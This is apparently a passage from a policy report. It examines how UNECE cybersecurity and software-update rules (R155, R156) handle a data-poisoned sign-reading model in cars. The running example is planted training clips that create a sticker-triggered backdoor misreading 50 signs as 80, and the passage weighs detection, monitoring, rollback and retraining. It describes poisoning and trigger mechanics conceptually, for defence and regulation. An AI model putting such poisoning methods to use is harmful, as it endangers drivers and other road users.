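High detection rates can also mislead because the studies test about as many poisoned models as clean ones, whereas poisoned releases are presumably rare in practice. If one release in 1,000 is poisoned, a detector that finds 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones will be right in fewer than 2% of its alarms. A manufacturer that releases quarterly would get only about one false alarm every five years, but any alarm would be hard to resolve. The engineers would expect it to be false, and they could clear the model only by searching for a cause that probably doesn't exist or by retraining without the latest clips.

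### The reply that R156 leaves the method open

A defender of R156 can accept all this and still consider the regulation adequate. Besides protecting the update file, the manufacturer must show that its processes for verifying and validating functionality are "appropriate". For conventional code, this might mean reviews and test coverage. For a model trained on clips from cars it doesn't control, it could mean a separately recorded test set, sticker tests and a detection method. On this view, R156 already requires whatever checks the risk calls for, and naming particular methods would be a mistake because they can become outdated and attackers would learn what to avoid. Neural Cleanse, for example, was a strong detection method in 2019 but had known weaknesses by 2021.

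The argument is convincing about the choice of method, but less so about who checks it. The manufacturer decides which method is appropriate, and the authority mainly examines that decision when it issues or renews the SUMS certificate. With quarterly releases, twelve models can go out during the certificate's three years. R156 does allow the authority to verify compliance at any time. It also requires the manufacturer to report changes that affect the relevance of the certificate, and starting to retrain on fleet data is arguably such a change.

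If another country's authority issued the certificate, the authority that approves the vehicle may not have audited the validation process. In September 2026, the industry associations OICA, CLEPA and CLCCR opposed the proposal to have one authority issue the certificate and approve the vehicle, partly because manufacturers would need several approvals of the same management system, and the task force reached no consensus (GlobalAutoRegs).

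The interpretation document would be a natural place to explain "appropriate". The April 2026 proposal to amend it is meant to promote uniform assessments and describes how manufacturers can show compliance through documents, presentations and audits (GlobalAutoRegs). A sentence about learned models in the interpretation document would give assessors without a background in machine learning something to ask about. It would not add a requirement, since paragraph 7.1.3.3 already covers the models' functionality. The task force's draft terms of reference, which run until November 2029, mention a possible classification of update categories. Retrained perception models could be one category, with their own expected checks.

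Even without new guidance, an authority could ask the manufacturer to test its own checks. One team would secretly plant triggers in copies of the training data and train, say, twenty models. Another team would then run the normal release process and report which models it would have stopped. If it stopped all twenty, the manufacturer could say with 95% confidence that its process misses fewer than about 14% of backdoors of that kind. If it stopped only three, the manufacturer would struggle to defend its checks as "appropriate". The exercise requires twenty training runs and covers only triggers the first team thought of, but it would give an assessor a result for the whole release process, which the confirmation required by paragraph 7.1.2.5 doesn't provide.

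## Whether monitoring after release would find the attack and undo it

If the checks before release miss the backdoor, the manufacturer can still notice it in cars already on the road. R155 gives the manufacturer duties for this period, but these are suited to attacks that break into a vehicle. In the running example, every car runs genuine software and the only symptom is a misread sign.

### The duties after approval

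Paragraph 7.2.2.2(g) of R155, in the text published by UNECE, requires the manufacturer to have processes to monitor for, detect and respond to cyber-attacks, threats and vulnerabilities. Under 7.2.2.4, this monitoring must be continual, include vehicles after first registration, and be able to detect attacks "from vehicle data and vehicle logs". It must also respect the privacy of owners and drivers, particularly on consent. (The paragraph refers to 1.3, which in the current text deals with replacement parts. Privacy is in 1.2, so the reference is probably left over from an earlier numbering.)

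For each vehicle type, paragraph 7.3.7 also requires the manufacturer to take measures to detect and prevent attacks on the vehicles and to support its own monitoring. The manufacturer must provide forensic capability, meaning the ability to analyse attempted or successful attacks from stored data.

When a threat or vulnerability requires a response, paragraph 7.2.2.3 of R155 obliges the manufacturer to mitigate it "within a reasonable timeframe". R155 does not give a number of days. The manufacturer's categorisation of the threat determines whether a response is required, so this paragraph sets no deadline for an attack that the manufacturer has classified as a recognition error.

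At least once a year, the manufacturer reports its monitoring results to the authority or technical service, including relevant information on new attacks, and confirms that its mitigations still work (7.4.1). The authority or technical service verifies the report and can require a remedy. If the report or the response is insufficient, the authority "may" withdraw the CSMS certificate (7.4.2), but it must do so once the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements (6.8). The two paragraphs are probably compatible, since the authority first has to judge whether a poor report amounts to non-compliance. Withdrawal can lead to the loss of the type approval, which puts pressure on the manufacturer, but it doesn't remove a poisoned model from any car.

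### What the manufacturer would see

Suppose that in September somebody puts a yellow sticker on a 50 sign, and 200 of the manufacturer's cars pass it every day and read it as 80. Their security logs show a valid signature on the June update, no failed logins and no unknown devices on the cars' networks. The logs show no sign of an attack because nobody has attacked the cars themselves.

Medam criticises existing intrusion detection for vehicles because it checks each vehicle and message separately against static rules, and so misses patterns that emerge only across a fleet. The criticism concerns messages between vehicles, but it also applies here, because a single car that reads 80 has no data showing that 199 others did the same at the same pole.

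The rule that selects which data cars upload probably won't help either, because a backdoor that works well makes the model confident in the wrong answer, and the car then uploads nothing. A rule that triggers an upload when the driver brakes for no reason the software has detected would do better, as long as drivers notice and brake.

The attack would barely change the fleet-wide error rate. If a million cars each read 50 signs a day and misread one in 1,000, they produce 50,000 misreadings a day, and the stickered sign adds 200, or 0.4%. The attack is much easier to see when errors are grouped by location. A sign that 200 cars pass each day should produce a misreading about once in five days, so 200 in one day stand out. To find them, the manufacturer needs reports of what the cars read and a digital map to check those readings against.

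Even then there would be false leads, because maps go out of date and cameras persistently read some signs that apply to a parallel exit lane. If the cars pass 400,000 different signs and one in 200 has a persistent disagreement of this kind, the stickered sign would be on a list with 2,000 others. It would be easier to spot if the list also recorded when each disagreement began. If an attacker leaves the sticker up for one hour, it affects only about eight of the manufacturer's cars, and their readings could easily go unnoticed.

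### When a misread sign becomes a security matter

The first sign of the attack would most likely be a complaint from a driver. The manufacturer would retrieve a clip and see the sticker. It could then plausibly blame the sticker alone, since stickers can also mislead models that nobody has poisoned.

In 2020, the security company McAfee put a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and older Teslas with a Mobileye camera read it as 85. According to MIT Technology Review, a Mobileye spokesperson suggested that the altered sign would also fool a human, and the company didn't consider tricking the camera an attack. That position is defensible when a model simply misreads a doctored sign, but a manufacturer that classified reports this way would also treat a poisoned model's error as an ordinary perception fault.

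A few simple checks could justify moving the case to the security team. The engineers can run the clip through the March model, and if that model reads 50, something in the last round of training changed the response to the sticker. They can then search the training set for the same sticker. In the example, two years of data contain 480,000 clips, or about 43 million frames, which a computer comparing 1,000 frames a second can search in 12 hours. If the matching clips are labelled 80 and come from a handful of cars, places or labelling accounts, an accident is an unlikely explanation.

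The search is less conclusive when the attacker used only genuine 80 signs, because every label is correct. The remaining clue is that the sticker appears almost only on 80 signs, which somebody looking for mislabelled clips would miss.

The engineers might also fix the fault without discovering the attack. They could collect 500 clips of stickered 50 signs, label them 50 and retrain. This is the normal response to a recognition error, and it might well override the sixty planted clips. It would protect the driver, but the planted clips would stay in the training set and the attacker could still add more the same way. Unaware of the attack, the manufacturer would leave it out of its annual report and confirm in good faith that its mitigations still work.

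### Evidence in the training store

R155's monitoring duties mainly cover the vehicle, while the proof of poisoning is in the back end. Paragraph 7.3.7 requires forensic capability as a measure "for the vehicle type", and a manufacturer could meet that requirement with event logs in the car.

There are two arguments that R155 reaches further. First, the clips are arguably "vehicle data" under 7.2.2.4 because vehicles recorded and sent them, and the manufacturer would then have to be able to detect attacks in them. Second, 7.2.2.2(h) requires processes that provide "relevant data" to support the analysis of attacks, and it does not limit that data to what a car stores. The second argument is stronger, because "vehicle data" appears beside "vehicle logs" in 7.2.2.4 and more naturally means data about the car's own condition.

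An authority that accepted either argument could pick one misread sign and ask the manufacturer to trace it to the model version, the training clips that resemble it and the cars that sent those clips. A manufacturer without a record linking clips to models could not do this, however good its vehicle logs were.

Automated vehicles approved under R185 will also have their driving monitored in service, but the car in the example does not need that approval. Experts were still drafting guidance on this monitoring in March 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs).

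### What the UN workshops have discussed

Authorities and technical services have compared their experience with R155 at a series of workshops, mostly organised by Japan. Ten had been held by May 2022, and a key subject was the CSMS in cases where two manufacturers collaborate or several brands sell the same product (GlobalAutoRegs, *Report of the Workshop on UN R155 Implementation*, 2022). In September 2022 the unresolved issue was when to accept foreign CSMS certificates (GlobalAutoRegs). In January 2023 Japan presented a table of questions and answers, which France, Germany and Italy suggested appending to the interpretation document (GlobalAutoRegs).

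GlobalAutoRegs' *Report from the GRVA Workshop on UN R155 implementation* (2025) covers discussions of software updates in national procedures, such as registration documents, and of vehicles built in several stages. None of these published workshop summaries gives a finding on monitoring or on the quality of annual reports, so they offer no evidence that the reporting duty has exposed an attack or that any authority has rejected a report as insufficient.

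A later five-country proposal would have one authority issue both the certificate and the approval, partly to clarify reporting obligations (GlobalAutoRegs). If two authorities are involved, each may assume that the other is reading the report on the sign reader. Germany has also asked on what legal basis duties continue after production ends, and which authority they are owed to. The answers determine whether anyone can enforce monitoring of the example manufacturer's discontinued estate car.

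An action plan from a November 2025 workshop on software updates is based on the premise that vehicles must comply with R156 at specific later times as well as when they reach the market (GlobalAutoRegs). It proposes a numbering system for approval extensions and a review of how updates affect existing approvals. These measures would help authorities track which software an approval covers, but not detect whether that software misreads signs.

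Misreadings might reach an authority sooner through R171, since the sign reader feeds a driver control assistance system. In January 2025 the chair of the task force on driver assistance proposed that authorities share information on incidents with such systems through DETA, the UN's secure database, following the model of R155 (GlobalAutoRegs). Authorities could then more easily connect similar incidents in different countries, provided that someone considered a misread sign important enough to enter in the database.

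### How long past corrections took

There is no public case of a carmaker withdrawing a perception model because of poisoned data, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary faults in driver assistance. American cases are the best documented because the recall reports that manufacturers file with the road safety agency NHTSA include a chronology. The first three cases below come from Tesla's reports, and the fourth from a notice by China's market regulator.

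| Case | Fault | From introduction to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, October 2021, 11,704 cars | An update caused false collision warnings and emergency braking | About two days |
| Tesla, January 2022, 53,822 cars | The software let cars roll through some stop signs | About 15 months |
| Tesla, February 2023, 362,758 cars | Among other faults, the system could respond insufficiently to changes in posted speed limits | Over two years from the first customer tests |
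| Xiaomi, September 2025, 116,887 cars | Highway assistance could recognise or handle certain extreme situations inadequately | About 19 months from the oldest cars |

In the first case Tesla released the update on 23 October, and drivers reported false warnings within a day. A communication fault between two chips had disturbed the neural networks that perceive other vehicles. Tesla returned cars to the previous version and began sending out a corrected one on 25 October. By 29 October all but 17 of the cars had it. This shows that a manufacturer can withdraw a faulty perception update within days once it knows about the fault.

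The second case took much longer, although Tesla knew about the rolling stops because it had designed them. It disabled them after meetings with NHTSA. The third case is the closest to a misread sign. NHTSA raised the concerns with Tesla in January 2023, and Tesla could find only 18 warranty claims over more than three years that might be related. Drivers evidently do not report most driver-assistance errors, or at least their reports do not reach the records that a manufacturer searches.

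A backdoor would resemble the later cases more than the first. The faulty braking affected cars everywhere at once, whereas the stickered sign affects cars at one place, and there is nothing to report until the attacker puts up the sticker. Almost all the time needed to correct the backdoor would therefore pass before anyone detected it.

### Going back to an earlier model

Paragraph 7.2.2.1.1 of R156, in the text published by UNECE, requires that after "a failed or interrupted update" the car be able either to go back to the earlier software or to reach a safe state. The regulation does not define "failed", but it defines the execution of an update as installing and activating it, and 7.2.2.4 requires that users can learn of the "success (or failure)" of the update after its execution. Failure therefore most naturally means that the installation went wrong. The June model installed without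 error in every car, so on this reading the requirement does not apply to it.

Calling an update "failed" because it makes a car misread signs would stretch the word, though someone could argue that such an update has failed in its purpose. The regulation's next paragraph also counts against this reading, because it mentions recovery only in requiring that the car have enough power for it during the update. The 01 series, which deals with the RXSWIN (GlobalAutoRegs), has probably not changed the wording. The proposed interpretation document covers safeguards for over-the-air updates (GlobalAutoRegs) and could explain what "failed" means, but it could not add a new duty.

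A manufacturer may also choose the safe state instead of the previous version, in which case its cars need not be able to go back. A car that does keep the previous version may overwrite it once the new one runs correctly. Many update systems also reject older version numbers so that an attacker cannot reinstall software with a known weakness. In practice, the manufacturer would package the March model as a new update with a higher number, sign it and send it out. This would mean going through the R156 decisions again, including whether the old model is compatible with everything else updated since.

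Going back to the March model helps only if it was trained without planted clips. If the clips arrived between March and June and the manufacturer finds them in July, it loses one quarter of improvements. If it finds them the following February, the September and December models were trained on them too, and the last clean model is almost a year old. The manufacturer also has to know when the attack began, because an attacker who needed several attempts may have planted earlier clips that nobody has connected with the later ones.

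Switching off part of the function is often quicker. R156 counts a change of configuration parameters as a software update, so the manufacturer could send a small update that stops the cruise control from acting on the sign reader's readings but still shows them to the driver. In the EU, the update would have to avoid disabling the speed assistance that new cars must have.

Article 14 of the United Kingdom's version of the EU type-approval regulation, *Obligations of manufacturers concerning their vehicles, systems, components, separate technical units, parts* (2020), requires a manufacturer to take corrective measures immediately if a vehicle in service does not conform to the regulation. A car with the June model may still match its approval documents, which makes non-conformity hard to prove. The article also covers vehicles that present a serious risk, and this provision better fits a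 hidden behaviour that can make a fleet accelerate. In either case, the list of target vehicles that R156 requires for each update shows which cars need the correction.

### Retraining without the planted clips

The lasting remedy is to train a new model without the attacker's data, starting from scratch or from weights that predate the poisoning. If the engineers continue training from the June weights, the backdoor may survive even after they delete every planted clip, since further training on clean data weakened the lane detection backdoor only slightly.

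The developer also has to find the planted clips. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies what a developer can do after identifying only some of the manipulated data. Most methods tested, including retraining from scratch without the identified samples, worked only if the developer had found most of the manipulated data. One method, which dampens the weights most associated with the identified samples, had limited success when only a small portion had been found. In the example, deleting forty of the sixty planted clips could leave either enough to create a working backdoor in the next model or too few. Nobody has measured how many clips that takes for a sign reader.

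The manufacturer now knows the trigger, which it did not before the June release. It can add the sticker to thousands of pictures of signs and compare the new model's readings with those of a model trained only on its own staff's recordings. If the readings match, that is good evidence that this backdoor is gone, but not that the attacker planted only one. If the automatic labelling model was retrained on the same clips, the manufacturer has to test it too, or that model will go on labelling stickered 50 signs as 80.
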